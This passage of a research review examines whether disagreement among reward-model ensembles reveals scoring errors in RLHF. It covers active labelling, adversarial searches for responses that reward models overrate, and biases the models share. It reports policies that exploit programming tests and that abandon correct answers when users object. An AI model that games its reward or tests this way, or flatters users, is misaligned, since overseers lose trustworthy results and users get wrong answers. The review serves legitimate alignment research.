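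The same caution applies to a more favourable recent result. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) compared a synthetic oracle with an ensemble of five preference models, each of which predicts the probability that people prefer the first of two responses. The paper sorted pairs of responses into ten equal groups by the variance of the five predictions. The ensemble ranked 92.0% of pairs correctly in the lowest-variance group, but only 59.4% in the highest.

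The gap between the extremes is large, but disagreement was a much less reliable signal for individual pairs. In 67% of comparisons between a pair the ensemble ranked wrongly and one it ranked correctly, the wrongly ranked pair had the higher variance, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions near 50% are also the most likely to be wrong, so part of the gap would appear even if disagreement gave no information beyond the average prediction. Abe and colleagues found a similar result for image classifiers.

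Both studies measured score error as wrong predictions about pairs, and both used an oracle in place of people. Banerjee and colleagues provide weaker evidence, because they collected ten scores per response and measured how much the scores varied, but did not check whether the variation tracked error.

### Good calibration with poor warnings

The averaged predictions in Gleave and Irving's experiments were well calibrated, and calibration improved with larger networks and more training data.

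This is compatible with the weak correlation because calibration is a property of averages. Suppose an ensemble gives the first summary a 65% chance of being preferred in each of 100 pairs. In 50 pairs, 65% of readers prefer it, in 25 pairs 95% do, and in the other 25 pairs 35% do. The average is 65%, so calibration is perfect, but the prediction is off by 30 points on half of the pairs. If the members agree equally closely on every pair, their disagreement can't show which half.

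Calibration depends on aleatoric as well as epistemic uncertainty, so an ensemble can be well calibrated even when its members make nearly identical predictions. Testing whether disagreement predicts errors therefore requires isolating the epistemic part.

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, did this by scoring predictions of several labels together. A coin example shows why this helps. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. But the chance of two heads in a row is 25% for the fair coin and 50% for the second coin, because its second toss always matches its first. An ensemble whose members disagree is like the second coin, since one label is evidence about which members will be right on related pairs.

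Dwaracherla and colleagues trained ten small output networks on top of Gemini Nano, a small language model whose weights they froze. A penalty kept each output network near its own random starting weights. The labels came from a simulator, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro. The ensemble and a single output network predicted individual labels about equally well, but the ensemble was much better at predicting labels jointly. Its disagreement therefore contained information that accuracy and calibration on single labels would not have revealed.

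### Choosing comparisons to label

Gleave and Irving also tested whether disagreement can identify the comparisons most worth labelling, as in query by committee. They used the 417-million-parameter model and real human labels. They repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of the one that seemed most informative, until they had 4,096 labels.

They tried three selection rules. The first took the pair with the highest variance among the members' predictions, and the second took the pair with a predicted probability closest to 50%. The third, a form of Thompson sampling, picked a member at random and took the pair to which that member gave the highest reward. Over five random seeds, none of the rules was significantly more accurate than random choice. The results were the same on news summaries and with only 1,024 labels.

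The experiment would have missed a moderate benefit. The same model trained on all 92,858 comparisons agreed with human labels on 61.8% of test pairs, with a margin of error of 3 points across seeds. Guessing would give 50%, so training on the entire set raised agreement by only about 12 points. A method that saved a third of 4,096 labels could easily change agreement too little to detect.

Gleave and Irving considered several explanations for the failure:

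- **Noisy labels.** Pairs with predictions near 50% are often ones on which people really differ, so a single label teaches little. This could explain why choosing the least certain pairs failed. Choosing by variance should avoid the problem if variance measures lack of knowledge.
- **Similar comparisons.** If all the comparisons are about equally informative, no rule can do much better than chance.
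- **A poor selection rule.** They thought this was unlikely to be the whole explanation, because choosing by variance had helped Christiano and colleagues in many simulated robot tasks and games.
- **Poor uncertainty estimates.** They put most of the blame here, because of the weak correlation in the oracle test.

They suspected that the estimates were poor because all the ensemble members came from one pretrained network and stayed too similar, but they did not test this by training ensembles from separately pretrained networks. *RewardUQ* later found that model size and the choice of starting network had the largest effects on the performance of uncertainty-aware reward models.

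### Repeated prompts

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) used the same summary data in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* and found a problem with the selection rule. Their ensemble consisted of small output networks on a frozen language model with 7 billion parameters. They measured disagreement as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions, which is zero when all members agree.

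On Reddit posts, choosing comparisons by disagreement alone again did no better than choosing at random. Melo and colleagues selected 320 comparisons at a time and retrained the ensemble only after each batch. Pairs that share a prompt tend to have similar disagreement, so this method kept picking the same prompts. About 30% of the prompts in a batch were repeats, and some appeared more than ten times in the first batch.

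They then added a term that favours prompts unlike those already chosen. The combined rule needed 33% fewer labels than random choice to predict preferences equally well on Reddit posts, and 68% fewer on news articles. A model trained on 24,000 labels chosen this way matched one trained on the full set of 92,858, so some comparisons were more informative than others.

Variety was necessary for these savings, but disagreement contributed too, since dropping either term made the results worse. Replacing disagreement with total uncertainty also made them much worse, which suggests that disagreement separated lack of knowledge from noisy labels to some extent. Disagreement helped even though the members shared a frozen pretrained network. The saving on Reddit posts stayed at 31% to 33% with language models of 70 and 140 billion parameters.

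Repeated prompts probably explain only part of Gleave and Irving's result. They chose each comparison from a fresh random set of 16, which makes repeats less likely than taking the top 320 from the whole pool would.

### Which disagreements are worth resolving?

Dwaracherla and colleagues sampled 100 new responses to each prompt from Gemini Nano and selected two for the simulator to compare, rather than choosing from a fixed set of comparisons. To judge each method by response quality, they used its reward model to pick the best of 100 responses and had the simulator compare the picks with ordinary Gemini Nano responses.

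Choosing the pair with the most disagreement worked very well at first but later fell far behind a rule called double Thompson sampling. This rule draws two members at random and compares each one's highest-scoring response. It matched the quality reached with 30,000 randomly sampled pairs while using about a tenth as many labels. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that seeking maximum disagreement wastes labels on responses that are already clearly bad according to the reward model. Double Thompson sampling concentrates on responses that might be the best.

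Disagreement contributed substantially to that advantage in this experiment. The best rule that used a single reward model also favoured high scores, but it needed far more labels than double Thompson sampling. Comparing high-scoring responses could still explain some of the advantage.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, did greatly reduce the number of labels needed by choosing the pair of responses with the most disagreement. They attached 100 small output networks to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, sampled 16 responses per prompt, and picked the pair on which the networks' predicted probabilities varied most. With fewer than 20,000 simulated labels, the policy matched one trained in the usual way on 200,000. They project, by extending the fitted curves, that the reduction would reach a thousandfold at a million labels.

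The tenfold figure combines the effects of continual updating and choosing pairs by disagreement. The baseline collected all its comparisons from the starting policy, while the new method updated the policy and reward model after every 64 labels. Asghari and colleagues also tested continual updates with randomly chosen pairs, and that version did much better than the baseline too. Continual updating may also explain why seeking maximum disagreement kept working here, because fewer of the sampled responses are clearly bad as the policy improves.

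Their examples suggest that the gain also comes from avoiding near-duplicate responses. For a question about the sentiment of a sentence, the pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." A simple measure of how much two responses differ might avoid near-duplicates without an ensemble.

In *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023) trained the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and estimated uncertainty with dropout in the policy. Their results were noisy, and they lacked the resources for many repeated runs. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) also reports better sample efficiency from Thompson sampling, but its method combines Thompson sampling with two other techniques.

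| Study | Source of disagreement | Baseline | Main result | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | Fully fine-tuned reward models | Random comparisons | No significant gain | Score error |
| Melo and colleagues | Small output networks, frozen language model | Random comparisons | 33% and 68% fewer labels | Score error |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | 10 small output networks, frozen language model | Random pairs of responses | About 90% fewer labels | Response quality |
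| Asghari and colleagues | 100 small output networks, shared language model | Training on a fixed set of 200,000 labels | Over 90% fewer labels | Response quality |
| Mehta and colleagues | Dropout in the policy | Random prompts and responses | Gains of over 13% at best | Response quality |

None of these studies tested whether disagreement detects unfamiliar inputs. The first two included unfamiliar news articles but used them to measure prediction error. Theory also doesn't yet settle which rule to use. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proposes a rule whose guarantee depends on how hard the particular problem is, whereas earlier designs mainly have worst-case guarantees.

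### When a clear contrast teaches more

*ActiveUltraFeedback* compares several rules for selecting pairs of responses in one system and finds little benefit from seeking uncertainty. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote responses, and an ensemble of small output networks on a frozen language model estimated their rewards. Each rule then selected a pair, and a large language model judged which was better. The researchers trained a new policy and a new reward model on the resulting datasets and tested both on standard benchmarks.

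| How the rule chose a pair | Policy's gain | Reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty about which is better | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30, according to the judge | 0.111 | 0.318 |

The gains are relative to the model before training. The researchers treat differences of at least 0.008 for policies and 0.02 for reward models as meaningful. Choosing the most uncertain pairs produced a meaningfully worse policy than choosing pairs at random. It produced a better reward model, but by slightly less than 0.02.

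Double Thompson sampling, which had worked very well for Dwaracherla and colleagues, was worse than random choice on both measures. It tended to select two good responses, and the label on such a pair is a weak training signal. Such pairs suit best-of-100 selection, where the reward model must separate the top candidates from each other, but are less suited to training a new policy, which learns more from a clear contrast between good and bad responses.

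The rule that produced the best reward model used the ensemble's uncertainty. It picked the pair with the largest gap between an optimistic estimate for one response and a pessimistic estimate for the other. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by a second rule of this kind were better than policies trained on 60,000 randomly chosen pairs. But pairing the responses the judge rated best and worst gave nearly the same gains without using disagreement, so most of the benefit seems to come from the difference in quality between the responses. The ensemble's practical advantage was that the judge had to assess only two responses per prompt instead of 30. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) likewise found that pairs with larger differences in estimated reward were valuable for training.

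Variety in the responses also mattered, especially for reward models. One method, which required no labels, always paired a response from a large Qwen model with one from a small Qwen model and assumed that the large model's was better. It produced the best policy, with a gain of 0.137, but by far the worst reward model, with a gain of 0.100. The researchers attribute this to the narrow range of responses.

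The value of a label therefore depends on the contrast between the two responses and the variety of the training pairs, as well as on what the reward model hasn't learned. Disagreement could locate errors accurately and still be a poor way to choose training pairs if most errors are between responses of similar quality. Likewise, if choosing pairs by disagreement greatly reduces the number of labels needed, that is only weak evidence that disagreement would identify wrong scores during reinforcement learning.

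## What does deliberately searching for disagreement find?

The labelling studies chose among responses that language models had already written. Bukharin and colleagues instead trained a policy to write responses on which two reward models disagree. In a test with a known gold reward, nearly all its responses were far worse than ordinary ones, and training on about 1,000 of them made a reward model harder to over-optimise. The search mostly looked for responses that the second reward model scored very low, rather than maximising disagreement alone, and this explains much of its success.

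### Training a policy to split two reward models

The method, Adv-RM, uses a target reward model with score $r_1$ and a second reward model with score $r_2$. One option would be to maximise the standard deviation of the two scores while keeping $r_1$ above a threshold $T(x)$, the target's average score for the starting policy's responses to the prompt. But two reward models can disagree about a good response, if one scores it high and the other even higher. Bukharin and colleagues therefore gave the policy a different reward:

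$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases} r_1(x,y)-\lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y)>T(x),\\ r_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The constant $C$ is large enough that a response below the threshold always gets a lower reward than one above it. Below the threshold, the reward still rises with $r_1$, which pushes the policy towards responses that the target scores highly. Above it, the reward also rises as $r_2$ falls, at a rate set by the weight $\lambda$. Bukharin and colleagues tried $\lambda$ values of 8, 10 and 12, so lowering $r_2$ by one point adds as much reward as raising $r_1$ by 8 to 12 points.

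Here are three invented responses, all above the threshold, with $\lambda=10$:

| | Target's score | Second model's score | Disagreement | Search reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.77 | −2.0 |
| Response B | 1.0 | −1.5 | 1.77 | 16.0 |
| Response C | 0.2 | −1.6 | 1.27 | 16.2 |

Responses A and B have the same disagreement but very different search rewards. Response C has the least disagreement and the highest reward.

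Bukharin and colleagues collected the responses that the policy wrote during training and kept those that the target scored above $T(x)$ and whose weighted difference $r_1-\lambda r_2$ had a z-score above 1.96. For example, suppose that on the starting policy's responses both scores have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. With $\lambda=10$, a response that the target scores at 0.5 meets the second condition if the second model scores it below about −1.8. A bad answer that resembles the training data could also meet both conditions, since they don't separately measure how much a response differs from that data.

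### Two correlations

Bukharin and colleagues used the gold-reward design of Gao and colleagues to test whether uncertainty indicates quality. They relabelled a public preference dataset with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, then trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on the new labels that differed only in random seed.

The correlation between uncertainty and the gold reward was −0.05 on the starting policy's responses and −0.70 on the adversarial policy's. The target's scores were similar in the two sets, which the researchers say helps isolate the relationship between uncertainty and quality. They conclude that high uncertainty is a useful sign of low quality, but low uncertainty is little guide to quality.

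Keeping the target's scores similar can make the measured disagreement depend mainly on the second model's score. If $r_1$ were identical for every response, the weighted difference would rank responses in the reverse order of $r_2$, and its correlation with the gold reward would be the second model's correlation with the sign flipped. The same holds for the plain standard deviation whenever the second score is the lower one. The −0.70 correlation may therefore largely show that the second reward model, trained on gold labels, gives bad text low scores.

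It is also unclear which quantity the two correlations describe, because the paper uses the same symbol for the standard deviation and the weighted difference. A simple calculation suggests that the choice matters. Suppose each model's score is the gold reward plus an independent error with the same variance as the gold reward. Then

$$\mathrm{corr}(r_1-\lambda r_2,\ \text{gold})=\frac{1-\lambda}{\sqrt{(1-\lambda)^2+1+\lambda^2}},$$

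which is −0.67 for $\lambda=10$ and zero for $\lambda=1$. The weighted difference should therefore have a strong negative correlation with quality even on ordinary responses. The measured −0.05 suggests that Bukharin and colleagues plotted the plain difference, or that the second model's scores barely followed the gold reward on those responses, perhaps because of arbitrary offsets between prompts.

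The two correlations may also differ because the search produces a much wider range of uncertainty. Suppose the gold reward falls by one point for each point of uncertainty and varies randomly around that line with a standard deviation of one point. The correlation is then −0.05 if uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.05, and −0.70 if it has a standard deviation of 0.98. The gold reward could therefore fall equally fast with uncertainty in both sets, and the correlation would still be stronger in the set produced by the search.

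The search still found errors in the target reward model's scores, but it did so by using another reward model's scores for the text. When the target gives two responses similar scores, it overrates the one with the lower gold reward by more.

### What happens with equal weights

Bukharin and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. They counted a search as successful on a prompt if the target scored the response above the starting policy's average and the gold reward was more than 1.96 standard deviations below that average.

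| Version of the search | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 92.91% |
| Without the filters | 73.27% |
| With equal weights for the two models | 16.41% |
| Without the threshold on the target's score | 0% |

The zero in the last row makes sense because a policy rewarded mainly for lowering the second model's score can write text that both models score low.

The equal-weight version, with $\lambda=1$, is the closest to a search for disagreement alone. The policy maximises $r_1-r_2$, which is proportional to the standard deviation of the two scores when the target's score is higher. About five in six of these searches failed to find a response that the target rated above average and the gold model rated very low. Some of the failed searches may have found moderately bad responses, which this strict criterion does not count.

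Searching for plain disagreement still worked better than over-optimising against the target alone. When Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy against the target for three times as many steps as gave the best policy, only 2.85% of its responses met the same criterion. The equal-weight search's rate was almost six times as high. Most of the over-optimised policy's responses were good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the adversarial search generated four responses per prompt and kept the one with the highest uncertainty.

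The 16.41% is therefore more relevant than the 92.91% for a developer who uses the plain standard deviation as a warning. The standard deviation can be large because one model overrates a bad response or because the other underrates a good one. Giving the second model's low score a large weight removes most cases of underrating, but it also assumes that the second model is right.

### A cleaner test

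A cleaner test would use the plain standard deviation in both the search and the measurement, and would compare responses with the same *average* score instead of the same target score. Suppose the two models score one response at 1 and −3, and another response to the same prompt at −1 and −1. Both average −1, but the models disagree only on the first. If the first kind of response usually has the lower gold reward across many such pairs, disagreement helps predict gold reward beyond what the average predicts. Fixing only the target's score cannot show this, because every increase in disagreement then also lowers the average, and either change could explain a lower gold reward.

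Disagreement should also be measured with reward models that were not used in the search. A policy trained to raise one model's score and lower another's will exploit quirks of that pair, so the gap between their scores no longer indicates how much other ensemble members would disagree.

The choice of judge also matters. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judge models from different families as stand-ins for true quality. The judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On open-ended prompts, a signal that appears to predict high quality according to one judge might therefore appear to predict low quality according to another. Human ratings of at least a sample of the responses would help show which judge is more accurate.

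### Searching public reward models

Bukharin and colleagues ran the full search against three large public reward models that were among the best on RewardBench at the time. People and two language models then compared each response the search found with an ordinary one. A search succeeded in this test if the reward model scored the search's response higher but the judge chose the ordinary one. This criterion is looser than the one in the gold-reward test.

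| Reward model searched | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Four annotators judged 50 responses per method without knowing which method produced them. They judged the two comparison methods, replacing words with synonyms and over-optimising against the target, successful only 13% to 24% of the time. All three reward models therefore gave high scores to low-quality text that simpler methods rarely found.

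The judges differed most on the 70-billion-parameter model, where people counted 83% of searches as successful and Llama 405B counted 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that language models used as judges can also be misled by such text. Relying on Llama 405B alone would have made this reward model look much more reliable than it was.

Bukharin and colleagues searched for disagreement between two models rather than within an ensemble of similar reward models. The second model was the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron when they searched the Skywork model and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron, and an in-house model when they searched the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron. Models that differ in size and training data can disagree in ways that models differing only in their random seed would not, so these success rates don't show how often a search using a fine-tune ensemble would succeed.

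Responses found by searching against one reward model rarely caused errors in another. Some transferred weakly for the Skywork model, but none transferred between the two Nemotron models. The failure to transfer from the larger Nemotron to the smaller was almost guaranteed, because the search rewarded responses that the smaller one scored low.

### Retraining on the responses found

To repair the reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired each found response with a response from the starting policy that had an above-average target score. They labeled the found response as rejected and the other as preferred. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data and retrained the reward model from scratch. Nobody checked the labels individually, so the method depends on the found responses being worse than the ones they were paired with.

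They then searched the new reward model for weaknesses and repeated the process. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded, though the model might still be vulnerable to other kinds of bad response. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the responses found by the search were too similar to one another.

Retraining changed accuracy on ordinary comparisons very little, raising the overall RewardBench score from 83.3% to 84.0%. The score on difficult chat comparisons rose by 2.9 points, while the score on easier ones fell by 1.1. Bukharin and colleagues also used RewardBench to choose which version of each reward model to keep, so the benchmark is not a fully independent test.

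The larger benefit was in policy training. In the experiments with a gold reward, policies trained against the new reward model did at least as well as those trained against an ensemble's mean score, or against the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Their gold reward peaked only slightly higher than that of policies trained against an ordinary reward model, but it fell much less afterwards. With real preference data, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as in ordinary RLHF.

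A simpler method called RRM, which adds responses from other prompts to the training data, was also a strong competitor, although its training was less stable. This suggests that the choice of bad examples matters. It does not show that disagreement is the best way to find them, because Bukharin and colleagues did not train a reward model on examples chosen only for a low score from the second model.

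The method uses three times as much computing as ordinary RLHF, 672 hours on A100 graphics processors instead of 224. Training a reward model takes 32 hours and training a policy takes 192. Two rounds require three reward models and three policies, two of them adversarial, which accounts for all 672 hours. The total therefore seems to leave out the computing for the second reward model.

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss responses that every reward model overrates. Retraining may leave these errors in place even when the search finds no more weaknesses.

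### Other ways to confirm that a response is bad

Adv-RM relies on a second reward model to decide that a response is bad, but other methods get that judgement from a different source. The earlier *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) has a person label behaviour generated for each of four search goals, including high uncertainty and high predicted reward. This takes human time, but it keeps good behaviour found by the search from being labelled as bad in the training data.

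*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) replaces the second reward model with an automatic comparison against a reference solution. Its reward model judges individual steps of a mathematical argument. A generator gets 1 point for a wrong step that the reward model accepts, 0 for a wrong step that it catches, and −1 for a correct step. Training alternates between the two, so the errors become harder to spot as the reward model improves. Using this reward model to guide solutions raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points over the strongest comparable method, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks and four language models. Reference solutions make the labels less dependent on any reward model's errors, but most open-ended prompts don't have a reference solution.

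A single reward model can be enough to find scoring errors if it is known in advance whether the policy will write good or bad responses. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, trained a policy on reversed preferences so that it would write bad responses. At each step, they picked the next word from the policy's most probable options, favouring those that raised the reward model's score. They kept the finished response if it outscored the response that people had preferred. In the opposite search, they used a policy trained on the correct preferences to find good responses that scored too low, an error that Adv-RM does not look for. Retraining on both kinds of response made the reward model more robust on average to changes such as padding and misspelling.

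### Does the repair extend to other weaknesses?

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, point out that Bukharin and colleagues did not test their retrained reward models against standard attacks, such as swapping words or inserting unrelated sentences. Tamber and colleagues found that training against one kind of attack often gave little protection against others, while combining several kinds gave broader protection and reduced over-optimisation in RLHF. They did not test Adv-RM itself, so a similar weakness there is plausible but unconfirmed.

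Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran Adv-RM as a comparison for their own method in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. Their method trains a detector on the reward model's internal activations and lowers the reward of responses that it flags. One test measured how often a policy abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. Another measured how often it passed programming tests by exploiting them instead of solving the problem. The results below are for policies based on Llama-3.1-8B.

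| Training method | Abandoned correct answers | Helpfulness | Exploited programming tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% |
| Mean of an ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% |
| Activation detector | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% |

Adv-RM beat the ensemble mean on all three measures, so searching for disagreement and retraining worked better here than averaging scores. But much of the bad behaviour remained. Before reinforcement learning, the policy abandoned correct answers 34.1% of the time and exploited the programming tests 3.8% of the time.

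Beigi and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to biases that both reward models learned from the same training data. These responses are fluent and resemble the training data, so the two models are unlikely to disagree about them. This is plausible, but the experiment does not measure disagreement on the failures. They also retrained the reward model on responses from their own search, which relies on the detector instead of a second reward model. The two rates of bad behaviour fell to 43.1% and 32.3%, lower than with Adv-RM, but helpfulness was also slightly lower, at 70.4.

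## When do all the reward models agree on a bad response?

Beigi and colleagues attributed the failures that remained after Adv-RM to biases that both reward models had learned from the same data. *Helping or Herding?*, by Eisenstein and colleagues, offers more detailed evidence of shared errors. As training changed the policy, their reward models agreed less and less on how to rank its responses. Yet policies trained against different reward models developed the same faults, such as overlong summaries. Newer studies find that separately developed reward models share biases too, and that changing the base model or the training objective does not reliably remove them.

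### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). They fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Each pretrain ensemble had five reward models built from different pretrained models, while each fine-tune ensemble had five built from the same one. Comparing the two kinds of ensemble tests Gleave and Irving's suspicion that members sharing a pretrained model are too similar.

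The experiments covered three tasks. For Reddit summaries, the reward models learned from the comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues. For assistant dialogue, they learned from people's choices of the more helpful reply. For news summaries, where the goal was factual accuracy, they learned to judge whether one text follows from another.

Two models larger than the ensemble members evaluated the responses in place of humans. One was a T5 reward model trained on the same data as the ensemble members, so it could share their errors. The other was PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model that was not trained on the preference data and chose the better of two responses.

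### Alike on held-out data, different on selected responses

On held-out data, the 3-billion-parameter reward models were right 71.4% of the time on Reddit summaries, 69.2% on dialogue and 91.3% on factual accuracy. The standard deviation across the 25 models was at most 0.8 points, so a developer who checked only held-out accuracy would have considered them interchangeable.

The differences appeared when one reward model selected responses and the others scored them. The table shows average scores for Reddit summaries at the largest size.

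| Reward model giving the score | One random summary | Best of 64 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one that made the selection | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.21 |
| Another with the same pretraining | 0.67 | 2.63 | 1.96 |
| Another with different pretraining | 0.67 | 2.35 | 1.68 |

The apparent gain shrank to 76% of its size when measured by reward models with different pretraining, and to 89% when measured by those with the same pretraining. Checking a selection with members of the same fine-tune ensemble would therefore reveal less than half as much overstatement (11% versus 24%) as checking it with separately pretrained models.

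However, selection alone could explain this gap, so it is not evidence that disagreement detects unfamiliar responses. All 64 candidates came from the starting policy. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also favours responses that the selecting model happens to overrate, so any second model will score them lower on average. If that were the only effect, the confirmed share of the gain would not depend on the number of candidates, n, and the share is in fact 76% at every n from 2 to 64.

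Two reward models with different pretraining also picked different best-of-16 responses 55% to 61% of the time across the three sizes and the two tasks with human comparisons. Models with the same pretraining did so 30% to 45% of the time. The choice of seed therefore affects what users would see, but the models may have disagreed only slightly, since a tiny difference in score can change which of 16 similar responses ranks first.

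The better evidence about unfamiliar responses comes from reinforcement learning. Every 2,000 training steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five Reddit summaries per prompt from the current policy and measured the rank correlation between pairs of reward models. The correlation fell during training, and it fell most when a weak KL penalty let the policy move furthest from its starting point. It was also lower between reward models with different pretraining.

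The rank correlation measures how similarly the reward models order a policy's five summaries, not the standard deviation of their scores for a single response. If training makes the five summaries more alike, ranking them becomes harder, and the correlation can fall even if the models' scores for each summary are as close as before. Disagreement probably did grow, but the rank correlation cannot distinguish that from the summaries becoming more alike.

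### What separate pretraining adds

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether ensembles also gave better results by using the members' mean score to pick the best of 64 summaries of each Reddit post. They measured the win rate, the share of posts for which the larger T5 model scored the chosen summary above one from the starting policy.

| Parameters per member | Single reward model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
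|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

At the largest size, the pretrain ensemble lost 10% of comparisons, about a third fewer than the single reward model. But size mattered at least as much as variety. Five separately pretrained models with 770 million parameters each (3.85 billion in total) did about as well as one 3-billion-parameter model.

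PaLM 2 also rated the pretrain ensemble best on Reddit summaries. On dialogue, both ensembles beat the single reward model but did not differ significantly from each other. Ensembles improved factual accuracy only slightly in reinforcement learning, and separate pretraining made little difference.

Reinforcement learning exposed larger differences, because it moved the policy much further than best-of-n selection. In dialogue with the smallest reward models, halving the weight of the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 had these effects on the larger T5 model's average score:

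| Policy trained against | Weight 0.05 | Weight 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Fine-tune ensemble | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Pretrain ensemble | 1.75 | 1.22 |

All three policies got worse, but the pretrain ensemble's policy declined the least. With larger reward models, the T5 judge's scores showed no such decline for pretrain ensembles. PaLM 2's evaluations showed more over-optimisation than the T5 judge's did. Eisenstein and colleagues infer that a judge trained on the same preference data as the reward models can overestimate the policy's quality. A developer who checks an ensemble against another reward model trained on the same data could miss errors for the same reason.

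### The faults that ensembles did not prevent

Eisenstein and colleagues then read the responses of policies trained against the 770-million-parameter reward models. They looked for changes that had taken the policy far from both its starting point and the preference data, and found five:

- **Lists.** About 8% of both preferred and rejected dialogue replies contained lists. After training against the pretrain ensemble, about half did.
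- **Length.** Reddit summaries roughly doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.
- **Copying.** The longest passage that a summary shared with the original post also doubled.
- **Brevity.** News summaries trained for factual accuracy quickly became shorter.
- **Missing numbers.** The same news summaries also contained far fewer figures.

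The researchers say that ensembling failed because every member gave higher scores to responses with these changes. Their main evidence is that policies trained separately against each member drifted in similar ways, although lists reached about 50% in only three of the five policies.

They did not report the members' disagreement on the exploited responses, and members can favour the same change by very different amounts. Suppose that doubling a summary's length raises five members' scores by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points. Every member favours the longer summary, but the standard deviation of the increases is about 1.6, which might well trigger a warning. The ensemble policy in these plots was trained on the mean score, so such a warning could not have affected it.

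The study therefore shows that averaging did not stop these exploits. Disagreement would probably have missed them too, though the study does not prove this. One printed example gives more direct evidence, since every member of the ensemble gave an above-average score to a wordy reply that did not answer the user.

People did not rate the five changes either, so some of them may not have been faults. For example, a reader might prefer a list to the dense paragraph that the starting policy wrote. The loss of numbers from news summaries is easier to call a fault, because it removes information.

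### Why members fail together

*Helping or Herding?* argues that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data. Reinforcement learning can move a policy into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Suppose, for example, the summaries in the comparison data are up to 1 unit longer than usual, and three reward models in the ensemble have learned to add 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points per extra unit. People value extra length only up to 2 units.

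| Extra length | Members' scores | Disagreement | True reward | Error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 9, 10, 11 | 1.0 | 2 | 8 |

Disagreement grows tenfold, so it could be a sign that the longer summary is unfamiliar, but it is still only an eighth as large as the error. Members can extrapolate alike without giving identical scores, as long as their scores move apart much more slowly than they move away from the truth.

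Of the five changes, this explanation fits length and copying well, because the preferred summaries were slightly longer and copied slightly more. The members could all learn this weak but real tendency and extend it too far. The explanation fits lists less well, because they were about equally common in preferred and rejected replies. The members may have given higher scores to something that tends to accompany lists, or they may have inherited a tendency to score lists higher from pretraining.

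The news summaries' high scores for factual accuracy may be correct rather than extrapolation errors, because short summaries without numbers make fewer claims that could be false. Even perfect judges of factual accuracy would agree on those scores. The objective did not reward summaries for being informative, and only changing it would correct the problem.

### Two readings of the same study

Later papers cite *Helping or Herding?* for nearly opposite claims. Bukharin and colleagues cite it as showing that disagreement among reward models effectively detects out-of-distribution responses. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) cites it when warning that ensembles do not eliminate reward hacking, and adds that all members of an ensemble may make consistent errors on out-of-distribution responses.

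Both claims have some support. Agreement on rankings fell, on average, as the policy moved away from its starting point. But the list-filled replies and doubled summaries were also unlike the preference data, and the reward models tended to favour them. The first claim goes further than the evidence, since Eisenstein and colleagues did not measure how many unfamiliar responses a threshold on disagreement would catch.

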